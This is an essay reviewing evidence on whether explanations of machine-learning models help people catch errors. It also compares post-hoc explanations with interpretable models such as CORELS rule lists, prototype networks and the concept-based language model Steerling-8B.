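In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies of 50 people each to test whether explanations reveal when an image classifier is wrong. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When the explanations were Grad-CAM maps for images of birds, people accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so people might have been just as trusting without the maps.

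In another task, people saw each photograph with four heat maps, one for each possible class, but not the class names. They chose the class they thought was correct, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people chose correctly for 71% of the birds the classifier had identified correctly, but for only 26% of those it had misidentified. They could still tell which class the classifier had chosen for 54% of the misidentified birds. The maps gave people some idea of which class the classifier had chosen, but almost no idea of whether that choice was correct.

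Kim and colleagues also tested image models designed to be interpretable. ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. People accepted 54% of its wrong predictions, fewer than with Grad-CAM, but they chose correctly for only 55% of the birds it had classified correctly. With ProtoTree, which arranges such comparisons in a decision tree, they chose correctly for 34%. People understood decision trees well enough, but their ratings of how similar two image parts looked had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's.

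*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, objects that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores these models use and asked people for ratings that were too fine-grained. The complaint about the scores is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions had overwhelmed people in pilot studies, and that difficulty is also a weakness of the models.

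Doctors should be better at judging a heat map of an x-ray than online volunteers are at judging one of a bird. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

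The clinicians then saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate models | +2.9 | +4.4 |
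| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for their benefit ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. The trial showed that clinicians with heat maps were still much less accurate than clinicians with no model.

In one case, the heat map for a model biased by age marked the patient's bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. The map seems to have been faithful, but it was incomplete because clinicians had to work out for themselves that the model was using the bones to estimate age.

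### Data scientists and their plots

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this problem. One of the others said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

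The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw SHAP plots for a boosted-tree model. The others saw plots of a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. Within each group, a random half saw plots with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged plots had less confidence in the model but were not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two thirds considered it ready. No more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the plots measured. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular, as other practitioners choose between conflicting explanations by a method's reputation.

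Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists over-trust these tools. Their study shows that the plots often failed to alert people to problems, but everyone in it used a tool, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The results somewhat favour interpretable models. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than the SHAP plots, and lost more confidence in the model when the plots were wrong. The two programs draw their plots differently, which may account for part of the gap.

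### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People who had a model's prediction and an explanation did better than people who had neither. But in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who had the prediction alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

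Individual medical studies show the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. The last gain was not statistically significant, even though the surgeons had already had two rounds of practice. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports that saliency maps and scores for each region had little effect on clinicians' performance in diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces.

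Most developers of medical models don't run such tests. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, another 2026 review, found that none of its 20 studies had checked whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them.

### Where explanations helped

In the 2025 study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations helped dermatologists on average. The 76 participants averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on diseased and healthy cases) with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The effect size was small (0.29), and while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. As the title suggests, the explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's own, which may have made them easier to use than a heat map.

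An explanation can also help by drawing attention to something people would have missed. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive writing, and all three kinds of explanation tested improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped. Most readers can already tell whether a text is positive, so highlighted words gave them little new information. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

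Explanations may be more useful for deciding when to delegate a task than for checking individual predictions. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to a model. Experts who first received an explanation of the model's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and with better results.

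People may also need to find out how often a model is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review. They compared people working with a model against either the people alone or the model alone, whichever did better. This is a tougher standard than Haag's. If people alone are right 70% of the time, a model alone 80% and people with the model 76%, the model has helped them, but they would have been right more often by copying its answers.

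Participants who got explanations but never learned the correct answers fell short of this standard by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who got feedback as well exceeded it by 0.30, although the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback also teaches people only about the mistakes they see. In the first apartment experiment, people learned the true prices of ten apartments in training, but the researchers kept the strangest apartments for the end of the test.

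Some successes are less impressive because of how the researchers chose the cases. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, explanations made people more accurate, but all the advice they received was correct, so anything that made them trust it more would have improved their accuracy.

### Persuasion and faithfulness

Better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a doctor alone in 70%. If the doctor follows the model in a random half of the cases, she will be right in about 80%. An explanation that persuades her to follow the model every time will raise this to 90%, even if it is entirely false. If the model's accuracy drops to 50% at a new hospital, the same explanation will lower her accuracy from about 60% to 50%.

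An explanation that doesn't help people may still be faithful. The apartment formula was perfectly faithful because it was the model itself, yet people still missed the mistake. To distinguish faithfulness from helpfulness, researchers can give some participants explanations known to be false, as Kaur and colleagues did with the rearranged plots. They also need to include both right and wrong predictions.

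More persuasive explanations do not reliably improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Of the 80 people who saw only a model's predictions, 24 were more accurate than the model. The share was similar with neutral explanations, but lower with explanations designed to be extremely or only slightly persuasive. Since it was lower in both cases, persuasiveness alone may not be the cause.

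People like explanations even when they gain little from them. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, explanations barely helped participants to find mistakes. Participants still said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

Many experiments also measure "appropriate reliance", which means agreeing with a model when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Jessica Hullman objects that this measure can count good judgement as error. If a doctor can't tell which cases a 90% accurate model will get wrong, she should follow it every time, but the measure would count ten of every hundred decisions as over-reliance. The apartment test is fairer because participants could see the three bathrooms and single bedroom before naming a price.

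## Comparison with models that are interpretable from the start

A court that uses an interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation of it, but it may have to accept less accurate predictions. Rudin considers it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and notes that a well-known chart of the supposed trade-off, from an American defence research programme, isn't based on data. For well-prepared tables whose columns have clear meanings, she expects simple models, such as logistic regression or a list of rules, to do about as well as deep networks or boosted trees (which add up the outputs of many small decision trees).

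One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. A court or bank also needs to know how often they conflict, and how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model.

### Three rules for predicting an arrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, describe CORELS, a program that searches for short lists of rules. The team included Rudin. From the Broward County data that ProPublica had published, CORELS produced this model of who will be arrested again within two years:

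1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule in the list that fits a defendant determines the prediction. Anyone reading the list can also see grounds for objecting to it. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, and the man's prediction changes when he turns 21.

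CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule (the final "otherwise" is free). With 6,000 training cases and a $\lambda$ of 0.01, a fourth rule would have to remove more than 60 mistakes to be worth adding.

Older programs add conditions one at a time, choosing whichever looks best at each step. Rudin says they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS can rule out whole families of lists without trying them, because a later rule cannot correct a mistake that an earlier rule has already made. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and two opening rules already misclassify 34% of all cases. With a $\lambda$ of 0.01, every list that starts with those two rules will total at least 0.36, so the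 program can discard them all. For the Broward data, the search took less than a minute. It ends with a proof that no other list made from the same conditions has a lower total on the training data, but the proof does not guarantee how the list will perform on new defendants.

On defendants held out of training, CORELS averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS 66.0%. The CORELS rule list uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, far less information than the COMPAS questionnaire collects.

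The comparison slightly favours CORELS, which learned from Broward County defendants, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. A fairer test would use black boxes trained on the same data. Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The accuracy figure also treats COMPAS as a yes-or-no prediction, although its ten-point scale can rank two people who get the same answer from the rule list. For ranking people, Rudin's alternative is a scoring system, which adds up small whole numbers of points. One of hers predicts arrest within three years from five terms, each of which adds or subtracts one point.

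CORELS and COMPAS each mispredict arrest for about a third of defendants. COMPAS's secret formula seems to add no accuracy here over CORELS's three rules, but neither model predicts arrest well. A short model can also be unfair, like the one based on age alone.

### Why a noisy problem may have a simple solution

Whether the police arrest someone depends partly on chance and on events after release that no questionnaire records. Such noise makes good and bad models harder to tell apart. Suppose that chance reverses the outcome in a share $q$ of cases, and that a model would be right in a share $a$ of cases without noise. Its measured accuracy is

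$$a(1-q)+(1-a)q=q+(1-2q)\,a$$

so any gap between two models shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$. If $q$ is 0.3, models that would have been right 90% and 80% of the time score 66% and 62%.

When the data are noisy, more models are nearly as accurate as the best one, so the Rashomon set is larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data also lead to a larger Rashomon ratio, which is the set's share of all the models in a class. This is partly because complicated models do worse on new cases when the data are noisy. Analysts who check for this choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best.

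A large set of nearly best models is more likely to include a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that, under some assumptions, one can prove before searching that a simpler model of nearly equal accuracy exists. For example, every pair of numbers is within 0.71 of a pair of whole numbers, so if the nearly best models with two weights fill a disc of that radius, at least one of them has whole-number weights, like a scoring system. With $d$ weights, the radius has to be $\sqrt d/2$, or about 2.2 for 20 weights, which is a much stronger requirement. This is a good reason to search for a simple model, but an analyst still has to find one and test it.

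Noise also makes the choice between models matter more to individuals. Semenova and colleagues argue that the nearly best models tend to differ more in their predictions as noise increases. Two models that each classify 66% of defendants correctly could disagree on as many as 68% of them, if they never misclassified the same defendant. A court that picks the simplest of the nearly best models loses little accuracy overall, but its choice may change the outcome for many people.

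### Additive models, boosted trees and pretrained models

An explainable boosting machine is an additive model that builds each feature's curve from many small trees. A lender could print the curve for debt, and an applicant could read off how many points her score would rise if she repaid some of it.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares this kind of model with nine others on health-survey data. The additive model scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8430 for XGBoost and 0.8439 for CatBoost, both boosted trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a pretrained model. The additive model was no worse than any rival within a margin of 0.005, which the researchers had set in advance. It computed scores for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. As the title suggests, differences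 between published results may come from leakage, meaning inputs that give away the answer, rather than from better models.

This is strong evidence for Rudin's claim, but only for one problem. Black boxes perform clearly better on larger benchmarks, especially models pretrained on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. Given a new table with known outcomes, these models can predict the outcomes of new cases without further training. *TabTune* (2025), which describes software for using such models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, two points would mean 2,000 more correct predictions.

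The advantage is recent. In *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with 51 datasets, a tuned combination of boosted-tree models ranked above the pretrained model TabPFNv2. By October 2026, according to Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, pretrained models held the top places and the same boosted-tree method, LightGBM, was 25th of 99. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a benchmark with 142 datasets and 41 methods:

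| Method | Elo rating | Room for improvement, classification | Room for improvement, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,429 | 9.7% | 3.5% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,092 | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| Random forest, tuned | 934 | 28.1% | 14.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | 874 | 32.2% | 25.3% |

In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a method rated $\Delta$ points above another should beat it on a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of datasets, so XGBoost should beat the linear model on about 78% of them. The rating measures how often a method wins but not by how much. The last two columns give the average percentage reduction in error from switching to the best method for each dataset. Classification means predicting a category, and regression means predicting a number.

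In classification, the linear model has only slightly more room for improvement than the random forest, but in regression it has much more. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among interpretable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tested 16 methods on 216 datasets. In regression, linear models did worst, and the best methods were explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. In classification, most methods did about equally well, and no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which would do best. So a bank that needs a yes-or-no prediction can try many interpretable models. If it needs to predict the size of a loss, a linear model's performance is a poor guide to what other interpretable models can do.

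Neither benchmark fully measures how much predictive performance is lost by using an interpretable model. BeyondArena includes no additive models or small trees, and Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with each other. The linear model's results probably overstate how much is lost on regression tasks, since additive models do better there.

Rudin also objects to comparisons on fixed datasets. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results then helped her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit. But the team can also train a black box on the cleaned data, so the example supports using interpretable models during development more than it supports deploying them.

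Some researchers are trying to make pretrained models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a 2024 model that reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model in one step. The paper's own method uses kernel regression, which predicts by taking a weighted average of known outcomes. A lender using this method could show an applicant which past borrowers counted most towards her score. She might still ask why the model treats those borrowers as similar to her, and the same question arises with image models.

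### Classifying birds by their parts

Rudin accepts that deep networks have large advantages with images, where a single pixel means nothing. Her approach is to make the last steps of the network readable. ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others introduced in 2019, classifies a photograph as follows:

1. Ordinary network layers turn the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers describing each region.
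2. The network compares every region with a set of prototypes. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one region of a training image, so people can look at that region.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the closest region.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

The similarity between the photograph and a prototype $p$ is

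$$\max_z\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the regions and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the squared distance between a bird's beak and a kingfisher's beak from the training images is 0.1, the similarity is about 2.4. At a squared distance of 2, it is only 0.4. With a weight of 1, the close match adds 2.4 points to the score for "kingfisher".

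For a photo of a bird, a saliency map could only mark the beak. ProtoPNet also shows which training image the beak resembled and how much that resemblance counted toward the classification. But it makes this comparison using features from its earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other deep network.

In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that ProtoPNet can rate images as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look alike. They misled the network with small, deliberately crafted changes to images, and even with the faint traces of JPEG compression. Someone who sees two beaks side by side will assume that their shape or colour produced the match, when it could have been the compression. Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch with ProtoTree.

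Meike Nauta and colleagues later proposed changing properties of an image, such as its hue or texture, and measuring how much each change reduces the similarity to a prototype. This can reveal that a match depends on colour, but it is itself a post-hoc explanation. In 2023, Nauta and others introduced PIP-Net, which learns to assign the same prototypes to two altered copies of an image. This should make its similarities closer to human ones. Each part that PIP-Net finds in an image adds points for a class.

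Prototype networks are only partly interpretable. Their final sum of similarity scores is as readable as a scoring system, but someone has to test what each similarity means. They are still a better starting point than a heat map, because an engineer can check each comparison separately.

### A language model with built-in concepts

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs published the largest attempt so far to build interpretability into a language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The researchers first used other language models to build a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "gradient clipping" or a sarcastic tone, and to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with those concepts.

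Steerling learns by filling in masked words. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which turns the text at each position into a list of numbers, $h$. Before the model chooses a word, an extra module splits $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat k$ combines the concepts from the library, $\hat u$ combines about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The score for a word $y$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, so it splits in the same way:

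$$\text{score}(y)=W_y\cdot\hat k\;+\;W_y\cdot\hat u\;+\;W_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ holds the weights for that word. If "football" contributes 2 points to the score for "goal", deleting that contribution and leaving the rest alone lowers the score by exactly 2.

Madsen and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the parts it names, and if the model saw changes of that kind in training. The second condition addresses the objection that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, and Steerling meets it for masked words because it saw them throughout its training.

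The three parts add up exactly to $h$ for any choice of concepts, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the concepts leave over. The output of any language model could be split this way. The split's usefulness as an explanation depends on how much of the score comes from the concepts and whether they are named correctly. During training, the researchers penalise the model for detecting the wrong concepts and randomly remove parts of $\varepsilon$ to encourage it to rely on concepts.

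They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in the model before instruction training, but this figure includes unnamed concepts. If "football" adds 2 points to a word's score, an unnamed concept adds 3 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 83% of the score, but a person can interpret only the third that comes from "football".

The names can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but a reader wouldn't know that it partly reflects gender. In their human study, annotators who were given the words most associated with a concept rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This is evidence that the names describe the labelled text, but it doesn't show that the model's internal version of each concept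 carries no other information.

The module also does not explain how the transformer detected a concept. Madsen and colleagues say they guarantee answers only to particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

They compared Steerling with open models of similar size, using seven benchmarks before instruction training and six after it:

| Model | Average before | Average after |
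|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so the concepts do not account for the whole gap. Steerling's training text also contained too little mathematics and code at first. But the paper calls these results "competitive", which is generous for a model that scores 22 points below LLaMA3 after instruction training.

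A better test is to train the same kind of model with and without the concept module. The researchers did this for much smaller models and found that the module reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. They also tried removing $\varepsilon$ so that every score would come entirely from concepts, but this reduced performance so much that they kept $\varepsilon$.

The strongest general-purpose models of late 2026 are black boxes. Nobody can follow their calculations, and their owners keep most of the models secret. People who need capabilities that only these models have do not yet have an interpretable alternative. This limitation does not affect a court or bank that only needs to predict one outcome from a table of data.

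### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Trade secrets are the most obvious obstacle. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could work out the prediction themselves. COMPAS is an example, since its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if Northpointe published it. Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and expects universities and charities to take an interest too. She admits that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work.

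Some companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, such as a borrower becoming more creditworthy. This answer is good for lending but weaker for fraud detection, where criminals could use a published rule to learn what to avoid.

Interpretable models can also cost more to build. Finding the best short model is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what makes the model readable. Many organisations have no one trained to do this. Rudin answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. This argument is convincing for a court system that will score thousands of people, but less so for a small clinic, which would probably need a model built and tested by someone else.

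The stricter rule also needs a definition of "equally well". With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of about 66%, the standard error of one model's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.34}{1000}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, so a regulator could easily miss a black box that was two points better. The cardiovascular study shows a way to handle this, with a large test and a margin fixed in advance. Someone would still have to decide how much accuracy a readable model is worth, and the answer should differ between a cancer test and a loan. Regulators would also have to repeat the comparison as black boxes improve, as they did on tables between 2025 and 2026.

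The weaker rule avoids setting a margin and would be easier to adopt, but a company could make a poor attempt at an interpretable model and report that it had failed. Rudin thinks the risk of criticism would discourage this. A program like CORELS would help, because it can prove that no better rule list exists for the training data under the chosen conditions. But critics need the data to check such a report. Outsiders could build a rival to COMPAS because ProPublica had published the Broward County records. A bank's loan records are private, so its regulator would have to check the report.
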